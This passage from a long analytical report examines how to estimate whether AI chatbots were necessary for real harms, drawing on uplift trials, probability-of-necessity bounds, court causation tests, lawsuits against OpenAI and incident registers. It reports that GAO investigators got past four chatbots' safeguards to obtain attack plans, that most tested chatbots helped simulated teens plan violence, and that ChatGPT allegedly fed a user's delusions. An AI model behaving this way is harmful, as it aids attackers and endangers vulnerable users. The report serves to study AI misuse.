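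Some of the other results favour AI more clearly. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025), although excluding dropouts weakens the protection of random assignment. The researchers afterwards added a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

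People in the study who used the AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so a long conversation in an offender's chat log isn't good evidence by itself that the AI mattered. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced, as an offender is when an interviewer asks what would have happened without the chatbot.

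### Tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from about the same time. They gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

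The study collected many answers from a small number of people. Ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern, and another 47 typically did one programming task each. The estimate is therefore less reliable than if several hundred people had each answered a few questions.

On one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem, the people with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this left the AI with less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. But it fits the expectation that AI would add less for a fraudster who already has a usable source saved on a laptop.

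The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so these tasks partly measure whether people will copy a correct answer. A person growing cells can copy a procedure but still has to carry it out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An offender who lacks a fact or a piece of code is more like Zhang's participants, and one who has to make something by hand is more like Hong's.

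The RAND trial most closely resembles the mail-server theft. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it because little was known about how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants cybersecurity challenges, some involving network operations. Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to choose a victim, pay for tools or worry about arrest.

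### Tests with nobody to help

Some widely reported tests of AI misuse have no human task. In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four chatbots' safeguards reacted, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. Each chatbot then produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

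GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed the chatbots, but its summary describes no comparison group that tried to make the same plans without them, so "weeks or months" is GAO's judgement rather than a measurement. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the user's experience. The investigators may have been better at getting round safeguards than most would-be attackers, and no investigator had to carry out a plan. Google and OpenAI responded that the tests involved earlier models, according to 1490 WMRN's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026).

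CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a similar test on ten popular chatbots. The researchers posed as teenagers planning violence, and eight of the ten chatbots gave them actionable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* lists school shootings and knife attacks among the scenarios.

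The AI Security Institute's findings on fraud were more reassuring. It ran 20,000 evaluations of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and concluded that the models posed about the same risk as a basic internet search (MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026)). This test had a baseline, but it still didn't involve an actual fraudster, and it left out AI agents, which can carry out tasks themselves.

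All these tests measure what a model will write for someone who asks in a particular way, but not how much better the person does as a result. To turn GAO's probe into an uplift study, researchers would have to withhold the chatbot from half the planners and have experts rate all the plans without knowing which planners had it.

The tests are still useful evidence in a real incident. They help show whether a chatbot could have given a usable answer, which is one link between an offender's obstacle and the harm. They also help show whether the offender had substitutes. If eight of ten popular chatbots will help, someone refused by one can probably get help from another. That finding is bad for the industry, but it makes it less likely that any one company's product was necessary for a given attack.

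### From an average to one case

The Lipitor lawsuits raised a general question, whether the drug can cause diabetes, and a specific one, whether it caused one woman's diabetes. Statisticians call the first a question about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects. Even a perfect trial can answer the first without answering the second.

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. As with the 100 fraudsters in the earlier example, the same average is consistent with different effects on individuals. If the medicine harms no one, the chance that it helped Ann is one half. If it helps two children in three and harms the rest, it certainly helped her.

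The chance that the medicine made the difference for Ann is called a probability of necessity. It is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl worked out how far data can narrow the range of values this probability could have. For a randomized trial, the result follows from sorting people into four types by what they would do with and without AI.

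| Type | With AI | Without AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | Success | Success | a |
| Needs the AI | Success | Failure | b |
| The AI gets in the way | Failure | Success | c |
| Fails either way | Failure | Failure | d |

If p1 is the success rate with AI and p0 is the success rate without it, then

p1 = a + b

p0 = a + c

probability of necessity = b ÷ p1

The trial measures p1 and p0 but not b, because each participant works under only one condition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = p1 − p0 + c. Since c can't be negative, b is at least p1 − p0. And since everyone who needs the AI would fail without it, b is at most 1 − p0. Dividing by p1, and remembering that a probability must lie between 0 and 1, gives the bounds:

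max(0, (p1 − p0) ÷ p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) ÷ p1)

Suppose 6% of people succeed with AI and 4% succeed without it. For a randomly chosen person who succeeded with AI, the probability that the AI was necessary is then between one third and 1. The lower bound is (6 − 4) ÷ 6. The upper bound is the smaller of 1 and 96 ÷ 6, where 96 is the percentage of people who fail without AI.

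In a group of 100 people, the high end of the range would require the AI to turn six failures into successes and four successes into failures. A larger trial would measure the 6% and the 4% more precisely, but the range would still run from one third to 1.

The range shrinks to a single number if AI never causes anyone to fail, because c is then zero and the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. But AI does mislead people. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, the only one of the five tasks that the AI group completed less often than the web group. It is therefore safer to treat the lower bound as a minimum than as an estimate.

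### What the laboratory trial implies

Applying the same formula to the completion rates of Hong and colleagues gives the following bounds for someone who succeeded with AI.

| Task | Lowest probability that AI was necessary | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 5% | 27% |
| Growing cells | 20% | 65% |
| Molecular cloning | 0% | 100% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 35% | 100% |
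| Measuring RNA | 37% | 100% |
| All three central tasks | 0% | 100% |

The upper bound is informative only for the two easiest tasks. About 55% of the web group grew cells successfully, so at most 45% of participants could have needed AI to do it. Since 69% of the AI group succeeded, at least a third of those successes would have happened without AI.

These bounds are calculated directly from the observed rates, which chance could have shifted a good deal because each group had fewer than 80 people. By a rough calculation, the true upper bound for growing cells could be anywhere from 49% to 87%, and the true lower bound could be zero.

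For the three central tasks together, the trial found no benefit on average, and the share of successes with AI that depended on it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The four people who finished with AI might all have finished without it. Or AI might have been necessary for all four while preventing about as many other people from finishing. The trial could also have missed a real benefit by chance, since the data are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by as much as 2.62. If AI had an effect that large, at least 62% of the successes with AI depended on it.

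A trial of this size can also miss the rare people for whom AI is decisive. If AI makes the difference for one user in 1,000, an AI group of 77 has about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, while a million users would include about 1,000. A company therefore can't use a null result to show that its chatbot made no difference to a particular attack.

A large average effect supports stronger conclusions about individual cases. If we treat Zhang and colleagues' accuracy rates, 5% without AI and 17% with it, as the results of a randomized trial, AI was necessary for at least 71% of the correct answers that novices gave with it. That is far more than the 20% for growing cells, which is a reason to choose a trial whose task resembles the step where the offender got stuck, not just one in the same field.

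### How offenders differ from participants

All these bounds apply to a person drawn at random from the trial's participants and working under the trial's conditions. Offenders differ from the participants in ways that could make AI either more or less important.

Hong's participants received hourly pay, an equipped laboratory and all the materials. Someone working alone would have to obtain these first, and the trial did not test whether AI would help with that. The participants could not study the tasks at home or use their AI models outside the sessions. An offender with no deadline could keep trying for months, and might eventually learn without AI what AI would have taught them in a week. The web group also had nobody to ask for help, so the trial probably overstates how much AI matters to someone with a capable accomplice.

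Participants got more help than an ordinary user would because the models' safety filters had been removed, but the models dated from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

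Real offenders also decide for themselves whether to use AI, so comparing those who do with those who don't can't replace a trial. Suppose 30% of fraudsters who use AI succeed, and 10% of those who don't. If these were trial results, the probability of necessity would be at least (30 − 10) ÷ 30, or two thirds. But if the AI users are also more skilled, and 26% of them would have succeeded without AI, the lower bound is (30 − 26) ÷ 30, or about 13%.

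### How much the intermediate steps add

Process tracers hope to get from an average to a single case by finding evidence for each step between the cause and the outcome. Dawid and colleagues calculated how far this can work under the generous assumptions that researchers know from experiments how each step affects the next, and that the cause works only through those steps. The probability that the cause produced the outcome is then the product of the probabilities for each observed link.

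In the example with success rates of 6% and 4%, suppose the chatbot can help only by supplying a working script. With the chatbot, 20% of people get one, and without it, 10% do. Of those with a working script, 22% break in, compared with 2% of those without one. These numbers produce the same overall success rates as in the example.

If police find that the fraudster had a working script, the lower bound for the whole chain rises from 33% to 45%. This is the product of the lower bounds for the two links, which are (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 50%, for the first and (22 − 2) ÷ 22, or 91%, for the second. The upper bound stays at 100%.

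The result changes much more if police find that the fraudster broke in without a working script. The chatbot could then have mattered only if using it left the fraudster without a script they would otherwise have had. Of every 100 people who use the chatbot, 80 end up without a working script, and at most 10 of those 80 would have had one without the chatbot. The probability that the chatbot was necessary is therefore at most 10 in 80, or 12.5%, and it is zero if having a working script never makes a break-in fail.

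Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests. In Ann's case, confirming an unlimited number of similar steps would raise the lower bound only from 50% to 58%. The best possible evidence would raise it to 67%. For that, the prescription would have to be the only way Ann could get the medicine and the medicine would have to work for every sick child who takes it, but even then she might have been healthy without it.

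By their formula, the best achievable lower bound is 1 − p0, so this kind of evidence can support a much higher bound when the outcome is rare without the cause. For the break-in with a 4% success rate without AI, the best achievable bound is 96%. Reaching that bound requires knowing that the fraudster could have got a working script only from the chatbot, which is usually the point in dispute.

Some steps are also more worth checking than others. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first was pushed and the last has fallen. Given only these facts, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1%. Learning that the second domino fell raises this minimum only to 46.3%, because it was already expected to fall, while learning that the middle one fell raises it to just over 50%. Investigators who already know that the chatbot answered will likewise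 learn little from finding the answer saved on the laptop a minute later. They will learn more from evidence about a later step, such as how the fraudster got past the error message.

A chatbot can also contribute in ways that a list of steps leaves out, such as suggesting the victim or encouraging the fraudster to continue. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) warns that researchers can't always reasonably assume they know every route from cause to outcome. If some routes are missing, including the known ones can raise or lower the upper bound, so the paper recommends calculating it with and without them and using the smaller figure. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) sets out a more general way to tighten the bounds using whatever part of the causal structure is known.

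Dawid and colleagues say that knowing what kind of person benefits from AI usually helps more than knowing the steps. Suppose the 100 people in the example are 10 skilled programmers, four of whom succeed with or without AI, and 90 novices, two of whom succeed with AI and none without. The overall success rates are still 6% with AI and 4% without, but any novice who succeeded with AI must have needed it. Evidence of how skilled the fraudster was would then largely settle whether AI changed the outcome.

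Trials rarely have enough participants to reliably identify groups for whom AI's effect differs. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on how well participants grew cells depended on their reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. They found no clear sign that it did, but they could have detected only a large difference.

### Combining a trial with case evidence

A trial can give an analyst a prior probability to update with evidence from the case. Suppose people like the fraudster tried to get a break-in script working in a trial, and their success rates matched those for growing cells, 69% with AI and 55% without. The prior probability that the chatbot was necessary would then lie between 0.20 and 0.65.

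In the mail-server example, the absence of a working tool and the message to a friend together multiplied the odds by 23.75. Applying that factor to this range gives a probability between 0.86 and 0.98. If police had instead found a tool that the fraudster had already got working (likelihood ratio 0.125), the probability would be between 0.03 and 0.19. Here the case evidence affects the result much more than the analyst's choice of starting point within the range.

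A trial can inform a claim about an incident only if both use the same baseline. Hong's comparison group had no AI, so the results can inform a prior about whether a person needed AI, but not about whether they needed a particular company's chatbot.

An analyst can also easily count the same fact twice. If all the trial's participants were novices, the prior already reflects how much AI helps novices, so raising the probability because the fraudster was a novice uses that fact again. The analyst can still adjust for anything that sets this fraudster apart from the participants, such as eight evenings of failed attempts or a friend who writes malware.

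For a serious incident, researchers could run a small trial based on the case. They might recruit 100 people about as skilled as the fraudster and give them the same free tool with the same error message, on a sealed copy of the server. Half could use the chatbot, and the other half could use only the web. If 45 of the 50 people with the chatbot got into the server and 5 of the 50 without it did, the probability that the chatbot was necessary would be between 89% and 100%, before allowing for chance.

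Researchers could then rerun the trial and let the comparison group use the second chatbot. If 40 of those 50 people got in, the probability that the fraudster needed the first chatbot in particular would be only 11% to 22%, even though the fraudster would probably have needed some chatbot.

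## How do courts and incident registers decide that AI was a cause?

An analyst can use uplift trials and case evidence to estimate the probability that a fraudster needed the chatbot. A court has to turn that probability into a yes or a no, and the editors of an incident register have to decide whether to include the case. Courts and editors use different tests of causation, some far more demanding than others.

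### What courts count as a cause

American courts usually start with the "but for" test. In a civil suit, the plaintiff must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. A 0.67 probability that the chatbot was necessary for the harm could therefore be enough to prove causation in a civil suit but not in a criminal case.

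The US Supreme Court applied the but-for test strictly in Burrage v. United States (2014). Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that included several other drugs. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant sold. Medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but they couldn't say that Banka would have lived without it. The court held that this was not enough to trigger the minimum sentence, but left open whether the minimum applies when the drug would have been fatal by itself.

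The court noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. California's SB 53 uses similar wording, referring to whether a model "materially contributed" to a harm. A script written by a chatbot could meet that description and still fail the test in Burrage.

In negligence suits, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991) for this test. The court in Mitchell said that it includes the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. The main exception is overdetermination, where two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm.

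The article also cites Bromme v. Pavitt (1992), a California appeal court case about a late cancer diagnosis. The court held that relatives can't recover damages for a death if the patient would probably have died even with proper care. They therefore can't recover when negligence takes away a 40% chance of survival.

Courts sometimes use an average effect to infer whether a cause was necessary in one case. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, required families to show that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. When a cause doubles the risk, the lower bound on the probability that it was necessary is 50%. Under this rule, a trial in which AI raised novices' success at growing cells from 55% to 69% would not establish that any one of them needed it, but a trial in which it raised accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from 5%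 to 17% would. The true probability may be higher than the lower bound, so a court that treats the bound as the best estimate may reject some true claims.

Liability requires proximate cause as well as factual causation. Proximate cause means that the harm is close enough to the defendant's conduct, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Traditionally, a defendant wasn't liable if the harm came through another person's deliberate crime. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct negligent. For example, a company that gives a stranger the keys to a client's house can still be liable if the stranger steals from the client.

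### Helping without being necessary

Someone who aids and abets a wrong can be liable even if the wrongdoer could have committed it alone. In Halberstam v. Welch (1983), a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. She had kept the accounts of his business in stolen goods. The court did not require proof that he would have stopped burgling without her help.

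Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) limited how far this reasoning applies to technology companies. Relatives of a man killed in the Islamic State's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that covers anyone who knowingly gives "substantial assistance" to such an act. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same services they offered everyone else, and the relatives did not allege that the attacker had used those services to plan the attack.

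A chatbot that answers an attacker's questions about a particular attack resembles that case less than a website that hosts a group's videos does. But the company must also know it is helping. An attacker may tell a chatbot everything about the attack without any employee reading it, and it is far from clear that a court would treat what a user types as something the company knows.

### The lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

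OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports an NPR count of more than 30 suits filed against AI companies before the Tumbler Ridge complaints of 2 September 2026. The suits concern suicides, mass shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users. No court hearing a suit over violence against others appears to have decided yet that a chatbot's answers caused the harm.

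The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, makes the plainest claim that AI was necessary to the outcome. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate's complaint says that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with it. Adams's estate is suing separately. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue, partly because whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. He was ruling on whether the two suits could run in parallel, but his reasoning also applies to causal analysis, since two deaths on the same day can have different counterfactuals.

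In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These arguments concern foreseeability and duty, so they could succeed even if ChatGPT's advice made the shooting deadlier.

OpenAI disputed causation in a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, who was 16. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said a full reading of his chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and pointed to signs of risk from years before he used it. Earlier risk makes it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT but doesn't establish it, because someone who has been at risk for years may also be more susceptible to its influence.

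In the Tumbler Ridge case, the victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December 2026. It also notes that the argument does not amount to denying what ChatGPT wrote.

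The motion contains new evidence about substitutes for ChatGPT. After ChatGPT gave her a series of cautious answers in the autumn of 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is the best public sign that she could have got later help elsewhere, but it comes from the defendant, and the complaint alleges that she consulted ChatGPT on the day of the attack. It also has no bearing on OpenAI's decision, made months earlier, not to call the police.

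OpenAI also wants the lawsuits moved to Canada. It argues that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, as are the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials, and that a Californian court can't compel any of them to provide it (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but these witnesses may well know the most about what the shooter would have done without ChatGPT. Moving the lawsuits might not change the basic test for causation, because Canada's Supreme Court confirmed "but for" as the general rule in Clements v. Clements (2012).

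On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats in the court filings secret, but tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay sealed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). That is sensible, but outsiders may never see the passages they would need to judge how useful ChatGPT's technical help was.

### When the missing warning is the cause

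OpenAI's comparison with psychotherapists goes back to Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists can have a duty to protect a patient's intended victim.

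In a suit over a failure to warn, the suspected cause is the missing warning, so the court considers what would have happened if someone had given a warning and the conversations had stayed the same. The plaintiffs therefore didn't have to show that the psychologist's words helped the killer. Similarly, a court could find that ChatGPT's answers made no difference to the deaths in Tumbler Ridge and still hold OpenAI liable for failing to report the attacker.

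The families would still have to prove causation, which could be difficult. In the earlier invented example, a report had a 41% chance of preventing the attack, based on a guess of 80% for each of four steps. With that chance, the claim would fail under the rule in Bromme. If the guess for each step were 85%, the chance would be 52% and the claim would succeed.

Other suits concern warnings to users. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn that it could be dangerous. The causal question is what users or their parents would have done if they had read a warning. A warning seems unlikely to have changed much for a person who already wanted to commit violence.

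### How lay people divide causation between a user and an AI

If any of these suits reaches a jury, people without legal training will have to decide what caused the harm. To test how such people reason, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited 689 people in Britain and the United States for five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the losses and how likely the losses would have been without each.

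The second experiment, with 159 people, varied who made the decisions.

| Who decided what | User as cause | AI as cause | Likelihood of losses without the user | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

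The first row describes a misuse incident. Participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. The gap in blame was wider, at 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. Participants therefore can't have judged causation only by how necessary each was to the losses. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people also consider who acted freely and who intended the harm.

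The third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. Participants again rated the human as more causal, by about 83 to 57, and again saw no real difference between what would have happened without the human and without the AI. The human was therefore rated as more causal both for giving the order and for carrying it out.

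The fourth experiment, also with 160 people, added the company that made the AI. In its misuse version, the company had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants did not rate the malicious user as significantly more causal than the company, though they blamed the user more. A jury that believed similar claims about a real company might also decline to treat the user's crime as the only cause.

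These results come from a single kind of story, and the group sizes reported for the second experiment add up to 162, slightly more than the number recruited. No judge instructed the participants on the law. The stories spelled out what each party did and gave participants little reason to think about substitutes for the AI. This probably made the AI look more necessary than it would in a real case, where the user might have another chatbot or a working tool.

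### What gets an incident into a register

Many registers build on the OECD's definition of an AI incident, an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase to define a serious incident, such as one that leads to a death or serious property damage. "Indirectly" allows for other steps between the AI and the harm, including a person's decision. It doesn't settle whether the AI had to be necessary for the harm, because both direct and indirect causes can be necessary or redundant.

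The Act also lowers the standard of proof. A provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". This suits a reporting rule, because regulators want to hear of a danger before the investigation is finished.

The AI Incident Database has a broader criterion and accepts alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". An AI system can be implicated in a crime without having contributed to it.

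*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that editors curate that database, whereas the OECD's monitor groups news stories automatically. For their study, the researchers therefore checked every report from the monitor to see whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found that most such databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved.

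The July 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, includes an explanation labelled "AI generated". The explanation cites a press article and describes the AI's role as "pivotal as it provides information that facilitates these harms". But it names no particular attack and does not address whether the attackers followed the chatbots' answers or could have found the information elsewhere.

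"Pivotal" suggests that AI was necessary, but the reason given supports at most the claim that it was used. Some of the press coverage behind such entries may also overstate the research, as some headlines about Boko Haram did. Readers of an official-looking database can't easily tell that the word was generated by software from a news story, though the monitor does carry a warning that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

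A register can also leave out an incident in which AI was clearly necessary. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. If a fraudster steals from a firm using a chatbot that works normally, the fraud does not meet this definition, even if the fraudster could not have committed it without the chatbot.

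### One theft under eight standards

Suppose a fraudster used a chatbot's script to get into a mail server, but also had a free tool that would have done the same job that evening. In that case, the AI wasn't necessary for the break-in.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the theft meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" cause | Necessity | No |
| Substantial factor in California | Necessity, with an exception for overdetermination | Probably not |
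| Aiding and abetting | Knowing and substantial help | Only if the company knew enough about the plan |
| Failure to warn the police | A warning would probably have prevented the theft | It depends on the police, not on the script |
| Serious incident under the EU's AI Act | AI led directly or indirectly to serious harm | Unclear, and the loss may be too small |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm in which AI is implicated | Yes |
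| OECD monitor | News reports that link AI to harm | Yes, if the press covered it |
| Security incident as Bieringer and colleagues define it | Harm through an attack on the AI system itself | No, unless the fraudster also compromised the chatbot |

If the free tool had not worked, the first two answers would probably change to yes. The theft would still qualify for the AI Incident Database and would not meet the definition of a security incident.

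Much of the difference between the standards that courts and incident registers use comes from the consequences of their decisions. An unnecessary database entry wastes a little of a researcher's time, and the editors can correct it later. In Burrage v. United States, the defendant faced a minimum sentence of 20 years if the court accepted a mere contribution as a cause.

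## What can a collection of incidents show that a single one cannot?

Researchers who collect many incidents may be able to estimate roughly how often AI changed the outcome, even if they can't settle any individual case. Adding up the probabilities that AI was necessary in each incident gives the expected number in which it was. If that probability is 0.20 in each of 30 attacks, the expected number is six. A civil court, which has to decide each case separately, would reject all 30 claims that AI was necessary.

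If the 30 estimates are independent, the chance that AI was necessary in none of the attacks is about 0.1%. But they may all depend on one assumption, such as how easily an attacker could have found the same instructions with a search engine. In the extreme case where that assumption alone determines all 30, the chance that AI was necessary in none of them is 80%.

### Counting plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots "supported" and compares them with experts' assessments of how terrorists might misuse AI. The researchers focused on practical help with plots, so they excluded the much more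 common use of AI for propaganda. They conclude that AI already facilitates terrorism and is quickly becoming a key feature of it.

These conclusions are about the use of AI. ICCT opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police said the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence" in the potential planning. No attack took place, so an analyst could ask only whether AI brought the teenager closer to one.

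Because every plot in the analysis involved a chatbot, the collection can show how plotters use chatbots but not whether they do better than plotters who don't use them. The collection is also small. Even if the twelve plots were a random sample and AI were unnecessary in all of them, the true share of plots that depend on AI could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, has a tracker with more cases. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article by the organisation's founder, reports more than 30 cases in which AI "served as an operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. They involved at least 11 AI tools, and the tracker links them to more than 70 deaths. The same plot may appear in both collections, so adding the two counts could overstate the total.

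Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), a Czech news story, calls more than 70 deaths "confirmed" in its headline. That may well be true of the deaths themselves, but AI's responsibility for them is unconfirmed. If the probability that AI was necessary for the deaths were 0.10 in every case, the expected number of deaths that depended on AI would be about seven. The total is also a poor measure of trends. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, gave it as "more than 30" in July, and Novinky.cz still gave it as more than 30 in November.

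Tech Against Terrorism has separately tested 27 models against a web-search baseline. For each request, it ran equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This weakens the argument that everything was public anyway, but it doesn't show that any of the plotters in the tracker received such an answer or could have used it.

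### What 832 banned accounts can show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a much bigger collection of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these users, 69% used Claude to help develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

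Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to conduct more sophisticated operations, though it acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Capable attackers may also have handed Claude work they used to do themselves, which could raise their scores without any increase in harm.

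A user's technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally weak predictor. Investigators can use this finding to decide which accounts to examine first, and it requires no comparison group.

The score doesn't measure uplift, so it doesn't support Guru and colleagues' further conclusion that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones. An attacker can score highly for being dangerous and having valuable victims, regardless of what they could have done without Claude. GTG-1002, the espionage group that could probably have hired ten people to do the same work, got the maximum score of 100.

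Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about, which could also distort the link with skill through an effect called Berkson's paradox. If there were 400 accounts, with 100 in each combination of high or low skill and heavy or light reliance on AI, skill and reliance would be unrelated. But if investigators learned enough about every account except the 100 with low skill and light reliance, all the unskilled users left in the sample would rely heavily on AI, compared with half of the skilled ones.

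The closest thing to a baseline is the remark that the median user tried 16 techniques, a breadth that five years ago "may have signaled" a mature, well-resourced operation. Security firms could check this against their older records, but those mostly contain techniques that attackers used on victims, while Anthropic's count also includes techniques that people may only have asked about or prepared.

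### Which incidents people get to see

All these collections leave out incidents, and the omissions can push an estimate of uplift in either direction.

| Reason for a skewed collection | Likely error in the estimate of uplift |
|---|---|
| Failed plots leave witnesses and devices | Too low, because the attacks that AI helped to succeed leave less evidence |
| Companies publish their most notable cases | Too high, because ordinary users who gained little are missing |
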